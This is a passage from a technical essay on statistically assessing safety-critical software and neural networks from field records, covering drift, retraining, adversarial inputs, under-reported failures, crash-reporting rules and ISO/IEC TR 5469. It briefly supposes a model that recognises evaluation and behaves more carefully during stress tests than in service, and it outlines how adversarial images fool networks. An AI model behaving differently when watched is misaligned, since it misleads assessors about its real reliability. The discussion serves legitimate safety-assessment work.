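On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this allowed the countdown to restart quickly if it stopped at the last moment, which happened once, in 1989. The feature served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

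One of the variables in this part depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Seven variables were at risk of overflowing in this way. The developers protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

On Ariane 4, a value that the guidance software calculated from horizontal velocity stayed within its limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value exceeded the limit. The backup guidance unit shut down first. The active unit, which had identical software, followed about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data to the main computer. The computer treated these as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't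 occurred.

In the formula above, a flight path this fast is a type of demand on which the system always fails. It made up 0% of demands on Ariane 4 and 100% on Ariane 5.

Schäbe and Braband treat the reuse of Ariane 4 software on Ariane 5 as a proven-in-use argument and assess its strength. Ariane 4 had flown 116 missions by 2003. If the system worked in all of them and each lasted an hour, it accumulated 116 hours of successful operation, compared with the 300,000 that SIL 1 requires. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because the rocket's early flight path could not bring the variable that overflowed on Ariane 5 to its limit.

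A statistical argument would have required a sample of Ariane 5 flights. According to Lions, engineers could have simulated these on the ground by feeding the system simulated acceleration signals and turning it on a table to imitate the rocket's rotation. To show with 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1% of flights, they would have needed 299 simulated flights without a failure, with flight paths drawn from the range expected for Ariane 5. The first simulation would very likely have exposed the fault, since later simulations with the real flight path reproduced it. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the system's specification, and nobody ran such a test.

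Engineers could also have found the fault without statistics. If the supplier had stated the highest horizontal velocity the software could handle, they could have compared that limit with the planned flight path. Lions recommends that reviewers identify and check every such assumption in the code. A trained network has no list of assumptions to check, so an engineer who moves it to a new setting has to rely much more on testing it there.

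### Drift

The Bureau of Indian Standards report distinguishes two ways in which a trained component's surroundings can change. In data drift, the inputs in service come to differ from those in the training data, for example because the seasons change or somebody replaces a sensor with a model that has a different bias voltage. In concept drift, the correct output for a given input changes. In the report's example, a component judges whether an operator is far enough from a machine. If the machine starts to run faster, the safe distance grows, although the sensor readings stay the same.

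Whether a field record carries over to new conditions depends on whether future inputs differ from those in the record, not on whether they differ from the training data. For example, a network trained on summer images and then used for three years has a record that includes three winters, so another winter is no reason to discount the record.

Concept drift changes what counts as a failure. Suppose the factory speeds up its robot, so the network must now detect people at three metres instead of two. Some of the 3,000 successes were detections at two and a half metres, which would now come too late. If the log includes distances, an engineer can rescore each approach, but if it contains only the word "detected", it can't support the new claim.

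### Retraining

Drift usually leads developers to retrain the network, which changes the component too. Conventional software can be changed locally. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards report, designers usually keep safety measures from interfering with each other, so engineers can verify each one separately. With a trained network, data added to reduce one risk can also affect how the network handles other risks.

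This happens because the network uses the same weights for nearly every input. Let s(x) be the score it gives to image x, and suppose it reports a person when the score is above 0.5. If retraining changes each weight wⱼ by a small amount δⱼ, the score changes by roughly

Σ δⱼ × ∂s(x)/∂wⱼ.

Retraining changes the network's score for almost every image, by an amount that varies between images. If the network detects people at scores of 0.50 or above, and retraining on pictures of reflective jackets shifts scores by up to 0.05, it may now miss anyone who used to score between 0.50 and 0.55, including people kneeling, carrying boxes or standing in shadow. The old record consists of outputs from the old weights, and a small change in the weights doesn't guarantee a small change in the failure rate, although most retraining probably does more good than harm.

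A factory that has stored its images can recover much of the record by running the new version on the images from all 3,000 approaches. If the new version detects everyone, it has a record without missed detections, provided the developers didn't train it on those images. Replaying stored data works less well for a car, because the car's actions affect what happens next. As Salako and Muhammad explain, a safe outcome after the monitor has braked doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers therefore have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on their model of other road users.

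Even establishing that a language model offered as an online service is still the same component takes some work. Zhao counts the weights, built-in instructions, filters, document search and request routing as parts of the assessed system. A new procedure for judging the answers can also change the measured reliability when the service has not changed.

Zhao therefore proposes that each claim specify a version, a group of users, a period of validity and the changes that would invalidate it. In the example, a customer-support model is acceptable if its probability of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5% with 95% confidence. If the conversations are independent and representative, 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough. A new version would need its own 119 conversations, which would be quick to collect. At the low failure rates required of a safety function,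 starting again after each update could take years.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

A field record can be used to estimate how often a component fails on inputs that arise by chance, but an attacker looks for inputs that make it fail and uses them deliberately. If a network that detects people misses one person in a million, the record may justify claiming a very low failure rate. However, someone who knows what the missed person was wearing could cause the same failure every day by wearing the same thing.

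According to the Bureau of Indian Standards report, people can systematically find inputs that fool a neural network. An optimisation procedure searches for a tiny change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that produces a very different output. By 2017, researchers had shown that physical attacks are feasible without access to the model's internals, and later attacks used stickers on objects. Inputs that fool one network often fool others with a different structure, so an attacker can search on a publicly available model and use the result against another.

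In the formula, the attacker chooses the tᵢ. Years without an attack provide no basis for estimating the tᵢ, because attacks depend on who has a motive and what they have learned, and attackers adapt when somebody fixes a weakness. Zhao therefore argues security separately from reliability. How much security matters depends on the installation. The Bureau of Indian Standards report accepts that protection is sometimes unnecessary if potential attackers could harm only themselves, such as a worker who would have to hide from the camera that protects them. This exception does not cover a saboteur who tampers with other people's overalls.

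Salako and colleagues describe stress tests that present difficult demands more often than service does. A good result in such a test carries over to service only if each qᵢ is the same in both. If a model recognised that it was being evaluated and behaved more carefully, its qᵢ would be lower in the test. Weighting the results by real frequencies wouldn't correct this, because weighting changes only the tᵢ. Records from ordinary service would be safer evidence, unless the model could also tell when people were watching.

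### "No worse than before"

If every change reset the record to zero, hardly any modern system would accumulate a useful one. Salako and colleagues think one could reasonably call IEC 61508's requirement of identical conditions "too Draconian". After a small change, the old record is no longer a sample of the process the assessor wants to predict. A small change can also reduce reliability drastically, but this is rare, so the old record is only a little less relevant, though it is difficult to work out how much less.

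When a system changes, regulators often ask whether the new one is at least as good as the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. One American procedure requires the maker of a new medical device to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to what existed before. Neither rule specifies how much confidence in the new system is justified once it meets the requirement.

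Even a little doubt has a large effect, as in the Sizewell B calculation. If an assessor knows that the old system's failure probability is 10⁻⁴ and is 99% confident that the new one is no worse, Littlewood and colleagues' formula gives a worst-case expected failure probability of about 1% for the new system before any testing.

They also warn that reusing beliefs about the old system as a prior for the new one can give results that are too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. Suppose the old system's failure probability is equally likely to be 10⁻² or 10⁻⁵. After 1,000 clean tests of the new system, this prior gives an expected failure probability of about 10⁻⁵, because a 10⁻² system would almost certainly have failed. But the change might improve a 10⁻² system to 10⁻³ and leave a 10⁻⁵ system as it was. A 10⁻³ system has a 37% chance of passing 1,000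 tests, so in that case the expected failure probability after the tests is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, about 27 times higher.

### From winter to summer

A short paper from August 2026 applies CBI to an unchanged driverless car in changed conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They count operation in scenarios, each a short sequence of traffic events, and want confidence that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. The assessor states three beliefs:

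- With 80% confidence, the failure probability in winter is at most 10⁻⁴.
- With 80% confidence, the failure probability in summer is at most 10⁻⁴.
- With 90% confidence, summer is no worse than winter.

The third is the "no worse than" constraint, which links the two seasons. It is supported by the assumption that adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. These shares make the belief plausible, but the authors chose the figure of 90% rather than deriving it from them. Summer could also have a hazard of its own, such as a type of glare that the car handles badly.

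Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate a confidence of 0.844 after 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 0.899, with diminishing returns. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

The confidence figures seem too high for the stated beliefs. The paper leaves out its proof, but we can check the result with one particular prior:

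| Prior probability | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | just above 10⁻³ | just above 10⁻³ |
| 10% | 0 | just above 10⁻³ |

This prior satisfies all three beliefs, so the guaranteed confidence can't be higher than the value it gives. That value is 0.827 after 200 clean summer scenarios and 0.847 when the 1,000 winter scenarios are included. The winter record therefore adds about two percentage points, whereas the paper reports five and a half. The paper's figure for how many summer scenarios the winter record is equivalent to is closer to the result from this prior, which is about 160. By either figure, the winter record provides some evidence about summer, but most of it doesn't carry over.

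### When a longer record lowers confidence

The last row of the table describes a car that never fails in winter and fails too often in summer. A longer clean winter record makes this row more probable relative to the others. With 200 summer scenarios, the confidence from this prior peaks at about 86% after roughly 2,000 clean winter scenarios, then falls to 53% by 20,000.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, had already found this effect for updated vehicles. In one of their examples, confidence in the new version starts to fall after about 500 million failure-free demands on the old one. The effect, which they call paradoxical, follows from the assumptions. Being 90% sure that the new version is no worse doesn't specify which cases make up the other 10%. Under the least favourable assumption, they are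 the cases where the old version was excellent.

The proposed remedy is a stronger belief called unconditional improvement. Whatever the old version's true failure probability, the assessor must be 90% confident that the new version is no worse. More failure-free operation of the old version then always strengthens the case for the new one, but the benefit is limited. If the old record is extremely long, the assessor's prior confidence that the new version's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ effectively rises from 80% to 90%. The new version then needs about 830 failure-free demands of its own to reach 95% confidence in 10⁻³, compared with 1,730 without the old record.

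The stronger belief is reasonable for some updates. If engineers add an independent monitor, such as a pressure mat in front of the robot, and wire it to stop the machine as well, the new system should fail only on demands where the old one would have failed too. The remaining doubt is whether the design or the analysis contains mistakes.

A network's safety record does not carry over after retraining, because the new network may miss people whom the old one detected. The assessor would have to argue from experience with earlier retraining. If none of 40 comparable updates had made the network worse, the 3/n rule would put the chance of a harmful update below 7.5%. But someone would first have to show that each of the 40 did no harm, which requires observing thousands of approaches per update.

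### Comparing conditions from data

All these methods need a description of the old and new conditions. Experts usually write down the conditions in which a system should work, known as its operational design domain, early in development. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive them from recorded data instead. They represent each recorded state as a point with a bell-shaped function around it, which has the value 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. If αᵢ(x) is the value of the i-th function at a new state x, the combined score is

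α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)).

A state counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold, which they set using recorded states held back for the purpose.

They tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain was known. The part that handles vertical manoeuvres had 622,110 recorded states. With the threshold set to exclude about 10% of valid recorded states, more than 99% of the test states that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But it recognised only 59% of the test states that belonged, and 46% for the part that handles horizontal manoeuvres, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain. When carrying over a field record, it is sensible to err towards excluding states, since the record provides no direct evidence about states it doesn't contain.

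The method can therefore help an engineer estimate what share of new inputs falls outside the old record. It would not detect the effect of the new rule about reflective jackets, because it discards repeated observations before drawing the boundary, and a few people wore jackets before the rule, so such images could already be inside. Christensen and colleagues also define two domains as similar if they produce the same set of outputs, regardless of how often each output occurs, and leave a comparison of frequencies to future work. They caution that the boundary shows where there are data, and that the area inside it may include unsafe conditions.

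Counting test results would be enough for the jackets. The factory could stage 300 varied approaches by people in reflective jackets, and if the network detected everyone, the miss probability for jackets would be below 10⁻² with 95% confidence. If the miss probability is 10⁻⁵ for everyone else, the overall miss probability stays below 10⁻³ as long as jackets account for less than about 9.9% of approaches. The factory could write that limit into its safety case and check every month that it still holds.

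## Detecting and classifying failures in service

To check each month how many approaches involve reflective jackets, the factory needs a count of approaches. If it takes that count from the network's own log, the log will show no misses however bad the network is, because a person the network fails to detect leaves no entry. The record of 3,000 approaches without a miss is evidence of the network's reliability only if another device, such as the light curtain, independently registered all 3,000 people.

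The calculations so far assume that the record contains every dangerous failure. In practice, somebody has to notice each failure, recognise it as dangerous and write it down.

### One failure in five

Suppose each dangerous failure has a probability r of being recorded. If dangerous failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, an engineer who divides recorded failures by hours in service is estimating rλ rather than λ. If only one failure in five is recorded, the true rate is five times the recorded rate.

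The probability of a clean record over T hours is then exp(−rλT), so the 95% confidence bound rises from 3/T to 3/(rT). The table shows the results for the factory's approaches.

| Share of misses recorded | 95% bound on the miss probability after 3,000 approaches with no recorded miss | Approaches needed for a bound of 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| One in two | 2 × 10⁻³ | 6,000 |
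| One in five | 5 × 10⁻³ | 15,000 |
| One in 100 | 10⁻¹ | 300,000 |
| None | No bound | No number is enough |

In the last row nobody is looking, so the record stays clean whatever the miss probability.

A longer record doesn't help estimate r, because the data depend only on the product rλ. Estimating r requires a second source. While the light curtain is still in place, the factory could compare the curtain's log with the network's to find misses, then check which ones the staff reported. If the staff reported four of 20 misses, the estimate of r is 20%. With so few cases, the 95% interval for r runs from about 6% to 44%, so the true rate could be about 2 to 17 times the reported one.

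Field data may capture only about one in five crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, investigated crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla mostly receives crash data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes that police reported in 2021. If Autopilot crashes are similar, an engineer would have to multiply the number of airbag crashes by about 5.6 to estimate the number that police would report. A claim about airbag crashes alone doesn't need this correction, but even the count of airbag crashes misses some severe ones, because a car needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send its data.

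### Failures that nobody notices

A technician can find welded relay contacts in a later test because the fault persists, but a network that misses one person may detect the next, so a later test may find nothing wrong. If the missed person stayed out of the robot's reach, nobody has a reason to look at the images. False alarms are much easier to notice because the robot stops and somebody has to restart it. A factory's record could therefore contain dozens of false alarms and no misses even if misses were more common.

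Suppose one missed person in 50 gets hurt, and the factory records only injuries. Then 3,000 approaches without an injury show that the probability of an injury is below 10⁻³ per approach, but only that the probability of a miss is below 5%. The injury bound is valid, but it depends on how people behave as well as on the network, and it would stop holding if the factory moved a walkway closer to the robot.

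*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) uses "silent failure" to mean a confident but wrong output that comes with no crash or error code. Such failures are common in perception components because a wrong output has the same form as a right one. In the emergency stop, a low score for a kneeling worker looks the same as a low score for an empty floor.

One study tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator, with a separate monitor to check its output against a rule. When a pedestrian was within 30 metres, the detector's confidence had to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of the images. The detector was 99% reliable in 100 ordinary scenarios. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, it broke the rule in 31, each time without any internal sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of those 29, low sun blinded the camera and the detector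 lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 images in a row. The monitor detected the loss because it had been tracking that person.

In the two cases that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor's rule required the detector to be confident and consistent, and it was both despite the wrong label. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. That works in a simulator, where the software has a list of the real pedestrians, but on the road that information would have to come from the detector itself.

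### Establishing the right answer afterwards

Engineers can find many silent failures later if the log contains enough detail. Salako and Muhammad describe how to do this for a car's safety monitor, which either allows the planned movement or intervenes. The log keeps the full input to each decision. Before anyone looks at the results, engineers fix a rule for when the monitor should have intervened, which may not use the monitor's own score. If the monitor allowed the movement and nothing else interfered, later sensor data show whether that was right. If the monitor intervened, engineers have to replay the situation in simulation without the intervention.

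The rule also determines whether a missed detection that doesn't lead to a collision counts as a failure. If the system misses a nearby pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the event counts as a success under a rule that requires intervention only when a collision would otherwise follow, but as a miss under a rule that requires intervention whenever a pedestrian is within a certain distance.

These three entries come from an invented log that Salako and Muhammad use as an illustration, with the time to impact added.

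| Entry | Distance to object | Closing speed | Time to impact | Monitor's decision | Right decision | How engineers established it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 23.1 m | 7.5 m/s | 3.08 s | Intervene | Intervene | Simulation |
| 420 | 22.4 m | 7.3 m/s | 3.07 s | Intervene | Allow | Simulation |
| 422 | 20.9 m | 7.3 m/s | 2.86 s | Allow | Intervene | Later observation |

Entries 419 and 420 are almost identical, yet the first intervention is labelled correct and the second a false alarm. Both labels could be right, because the full input contains more than distance and speed. But nobody can check them against what would have happened without the interventions. The same difficulty arises when a human safety driver takes over from a car that might have braked in time by itself.

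Reviewing only the interventions would find none of the misses, although it would take less work. Spot checks of the other decisions are also of limited use, because reviewers would have to examine 75,000 decisions and find no misses to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in 25,000 is a miss.

Some cases stay unresolved even after careful review. NHTSA examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It attributed 165 to another vehicle, found that 81 were unrelated to Autopilot or happened when it was not fully engaged, and classed 131 as indeterminate. Counting the rest as relevant gives 579 crashes, or 710 if the indeterminate ones are included.

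### Two false alarms and two misses

Salako and Muhammad mainly ask what an assessor loses when the log records that the monitor failed but not how. In their example log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions under one set of driving conditions, of which two are false alarms, two are misses and the other 49,996 are correct.

By the ordinary formula, two misses in 50,000 decisions put the miss probability below 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. If the log showed only four failures of unknown type, an engineer could count all four as misses, and the bound would rise to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Here the cautious reading of a coarse log is safe and costs little. (Both figures are per decision. If only 500 of the decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 0.4% of the situations that mattered.)

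Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which gives the least favourable conclusion compatible with the assessor's stated beliefs, can behave quite differently. Salako and Muhammad show this in separate scenarios with no failures, one failure or two. Let P be the probability that a decision is a false alarm and Q the probability that it is a miss. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that P + Q is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and wants 95% confidence that it is at most b, a slightly higher limit. As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, the assessor needs the same number of decisions whether or not the log separates false alarms from misses.

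Suppose an assessor reaches 95% confidence in the monitor after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, and the monitor then fails once. The assessor's confidence drops, and the number of further correct decisions needed to restore it depends on what the log records.

| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Only that the monitor failed | About 10¹⁰ |
| The type of failure, and that P and Q are each at least 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10¹³ |
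| The type of failure, with a minimum only for P + Q | No number is enough |

A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day and make ten decisions a second would take four weeks to make 10¹⁰ decisions and 76 years to make 10¹³.

The difference comes from how surprising the failure is. Let ε be the target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each correct decision slightly favours a good monitor, which fails with probability ε, over a bad one, which fails with probability b. A failure favours the bad monitor by a factor R, the number of times more likely it is to come from the bad monitor than from the good one. Making up for it takes about

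ln R / (b − ε)

further correct decisions, and in this example b − ε is about 8.3 × 10⁻¹³.

If the assessor knows only that the monitor failed, R is b/ε, or about 1.008, because the two monitors fail almost equally often. The formula then gives about 9 × 10⁹ decisions. The result can be very different if the log shows that the failure was a false alarm. The assessor's stated belief concerns only the sum P + Q, so it allows a good monitor whose errors are nearly all misses, with one false alarm in 10¹⁵ decisions, and a bad monitor whose errors are nearly all false alarms. In that case, R is about 109,000 and the formula gives 1.4 × 10¹³ decisions. If P could be zero, a single false alarm could rule out the good monitor, and the assessor's confidence would stay at zero.

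A coarse log can therefore make even a CBI result dangerously optimistic, because CBI guarantees the worst case only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor uses. When the types of failure are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and reporting the lowest. Two failures could be two false alarms, two misses or one of each, so the assessor would do three calculations.

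The worst case here is rather contrived. If the failure had been a miss, the least favourable prior would have been the reverse, with a good monitor that almost never misses. Salako and Muhammad accept that nobody could choose such a prior before seeing the failure. But the gap would remain large with a higher minimum than 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessor could justify a minimum of 10⁻¹¹ for each kind of error, the same formula would still require about 3 × 10¹² decisions, some 300 times the figure for the coarse log. Assessors should therefore probably state separate beliefs about false alarms and misses, and insist on a log that distinguishes them.

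The study assumes that every label in the log is correct. Its targets are illustrative, and it doesn't convert its results into failures per hour.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise says the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car's detection system had not registered that she was underneath.

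Federal rules at the time required companies to report a crash within a day, update the report after 10 and 30 days, and describe events before, during and after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's findings with a California regulator. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The paralegal who wrote the first report that day said they did not know about the dragging, and the report omitted it. Before the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were updates on the incident or the pedestrian's condition. One answered no, meaning only that there was no medical news, and the second report stated that there were no updates. The dragging first appeared in the third report, on 3 November.

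All three reports describe the same crash, so they would give the same count of crashes but not of dangerous failures. From the first two, an assessor would probably conclude that another driver had caused a collision the Cruise car couldn't avoid, and record no dangerous failure. The third describes the car driving on with a person underneath it, which would count as a dangerous failure. If this was the only one in T hours, counting it raises the 95% upper bound on the dangerous failure rate from 3.00/T to 4.74/T.

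The omission also concealed a systematic failure. The software was designed to pull the car over after some collisions, so any car in the fleet could have pulled over after misjudging an impact. A reader of the first two reports would have had no reason to look for this fault.

NHTSA had the full video as well as the written reports, because Cruise sent it the video on the afternoon of 3 October. When the agency opened an investigation two weeks later, it listed four incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise had reported two, and the agency knew of the other two only from social media, though they may not have met the reporting threshold. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

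Quinn Emanuel's long investigation of Cruise still left gaps. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents but couldn't establish conclusively which video Cruise had shown to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Fortune (2024) reports that nobody could determine exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions.

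### American crash reports

The current federal rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. They cover crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. They are stricter for automated driving systems, which can do all the driving under at least some conditions, than for Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human supervises.

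| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
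| Property damage up to $1,000 | Monthly report if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |
| No impact | No report | No report |

The tow-away rule used to apply to Level 2 systems too. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, criticised NHTSA for dropping it and for missing a chance to address under-reporting. In addition, a company is required to report only the crashes it has notice of. The order defines notice broadly, including media reports and unverified allegations, but crashes the company never hears about are missing from the data.

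The last row of the table leaves out most silent failures and some conspicuous ones. In July 2026, NHTSA told companies to stop their driverless vehicles from entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). The reporting order wouldn't require a report when a car delays an ambulance without touching anything, although NHTSA can investigate such incidents through its other powers. In Streetsblog USA (2022), the safety researcher Philip Koopman argued for collecting data on every mistake, including minor collisions and red lights that a car runs without hitting anyone. That would raise r considerably, but somebody would still have to notice the mistakes.

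The order requires reports of crashes but not of the distance driven, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports alone. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential three items that an outside assessor needs: the version of the automation, to know which component failed; whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, to compare operational profiles; and the written account of the crash, to classify the failure. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies, from the federal filings, three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's automation was reportedly engaged, but the redactions limit what the public can learn about them.

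## What current guidance says about machine learning in safety functions

Even with a complete record of a network's failures, an assessor needs to know how much weight the rules allow that record. No standard yet exists for the emergency stop's network. The closest document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued unchanged in June 2024. According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it.

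A technical report contains information but no requirements. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts and other outside organisations still treat such reports as a guide to good practice.

### Classes and usage levels

TR 5469 classifies AI by how well engineers can show that it is safe, and by what it does in the system. There are three technology classes:

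- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear function whose parameters an engineer set by hand would often qualify.
- Class II: existing standards cover the technology only partly, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards don't cover it, and nobody knows additional methods that would be enough.

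One component can contain elements of different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

The usage level depends on the component's job. The table applies each level to the factory.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | The network opens the relay |
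| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network checks whether the camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the program that opens the relay |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the lens check |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network slows the robot when people approach, so the light curtain has to act less often |
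| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A network on a separate computer counts visitors |

Class and level together determine what an engineer can do.

| Level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards and additional requirements suited to the level | No adequate methods known |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

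Components at levels A1 to C must finish learning before they go into operation. Only level D components may continue learning after that. This restriction helps anyone who wants to use a field record, because continued learning turns a component into a different one.

The boundary between Class II and Class III depends on what engineers currently know how to do, so a network could change class without being modified. TR 5469 gives no numerical test for the boundary, and two competent assessors could easily classify the same network differently.

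### The passages on statistics

TR 5469 has no proven-in-use clause for AI. What it offers on the subject is spread over four places.

Subclause 8.4.1 covers environments too complex to describe fully, in which even a deterministic network can appear to behave randomly. Safety engineers already make statistical assumptions about random hardware failures and about software proven in use. According to the subclause, extending these assumptions to the operating environment is "a relatively novel approach" that is relevant to AI.

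Subclause 10.2.5 describes the approach. Engineers treat the AI system as a mathematical model whose output is probabilistic. They can't obtain a hard upper limit on its error rate, but they can calculate a confidence interval for a given distribution of inputs. The key assumption is that the test data are "sufficiently similar" to the data in service. This is the Bernoulli model again, and Ladkin objected to the same phrase in IEC 61508, where nobody has defined how similar is sufficient either.

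The same subclause recommends including more of the rare events that would do the most harm, in proportion to their risk instead of their real frequency. When one approach in a thousand involved a reflective jacket, 3,000 approaches without a miss limited the miss probability to 0.1% overall but only to 63% for jackets. If half of the 3,000 involve jackets, the limit for jackets falls to 0.2% while the limit for the real mix doubles to 0.2%, which is probably a good trade-off for a safety function.

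Under subclause 9.5, once an AI system is approved and operating, its incident statistics provide "ongoing evidence of safety performance", and engineers add the reported incidents to their test scenarios. Where nobody can prove that a core function is correct, engineers derive an acceptable failure rate from the goal for the whole system and then work out how much testing they need. The evidence for approval therefore comes mainly from tests, and the later field record can confirm the approval or cast doubt on it. If that record contains only reported incidents, it will miss silent failures.

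Annex A goes through the software techniques in IEC 61508. Probabilistic testing is applicable if engineers define a target probability and specify the test set systematically. Data recording and analysis is also applicable, but the annex takes it to mean managing the training and test data, not logging failures in service. For development tools, the annex allows engineers to consider "increased confidence from use", so a record of past use might count as some evidence for a program that translates trained models into machine code. But the annex applies only to Class I elements, and none of these entries establishes how much a trained network's record of use should count as evidence of its safety.

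One entry in the annex describes software that stores nothing between runs as inappropriate for AI, without giving a reason. This is puzzling, because the emergency stop's network could process each image separately and store nothing. Doing so would make it easier to defend the assumption that separate approaches are independent trials.

### Can statistics justify Class III?

According to the end of Subclause 10.2.5, engineers consider this statistical information in the justification for both Class II and Class III. This is hard to reconcile with the classification table, which lists no adequate methods for Class III at any level from A1 to C.

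Under these definitions, if statistical evidence were enough to show that a network achieves the necessary risk reduction, an adequate method would exist and the network would belong in Class II. Otherwise it would stay in Class III, and the table would give no basis for using it. Statistics could therefore help an assessor move a network into Class II, but they can't justify a safety function that depends on a network still in Class III. This reading fits the scope of clause 9, which contains the passage on incident statistics and covers only Class II.

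How much evidence would be enough to move a network is a separate matter, and TR 5469 gives no figure for it.

### A network that stops a machine

TR 5469 includes a worked example much like the emergency stop. A driverless platform carries materials around a warehouse. Its cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to everything in view. Conventional software turns these estimates into a three-dimensional scene and checks whether anything is too close. If so, the platform stops. Only the network and its output need special treatment, because existing standards cover the rest. The network is Class II, and its usage level is A1 because it can trigger a stop without a human decision.

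The class depends on whether engineers can find suitable methods for each of a list of desirable properties, such as robustness and verifiability. The published example works through only verifiability in detail. Its evidence includes performance measures for pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets, independently reviewed results, and a rule fixed in advance for when testing is complete. It includes no failure rate or field record. In the example, the network is Class II because methods can be identified for every property, which is weaker than showing that those methods reduce the risk enough.

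The stopping rule matters because factory testers who could start again after every miss would eventually get 3,000 approaches in a row without a miss from almost any network. A network that misses one person in every 1,000 would reach 3,000 in about one attempt in twenty.

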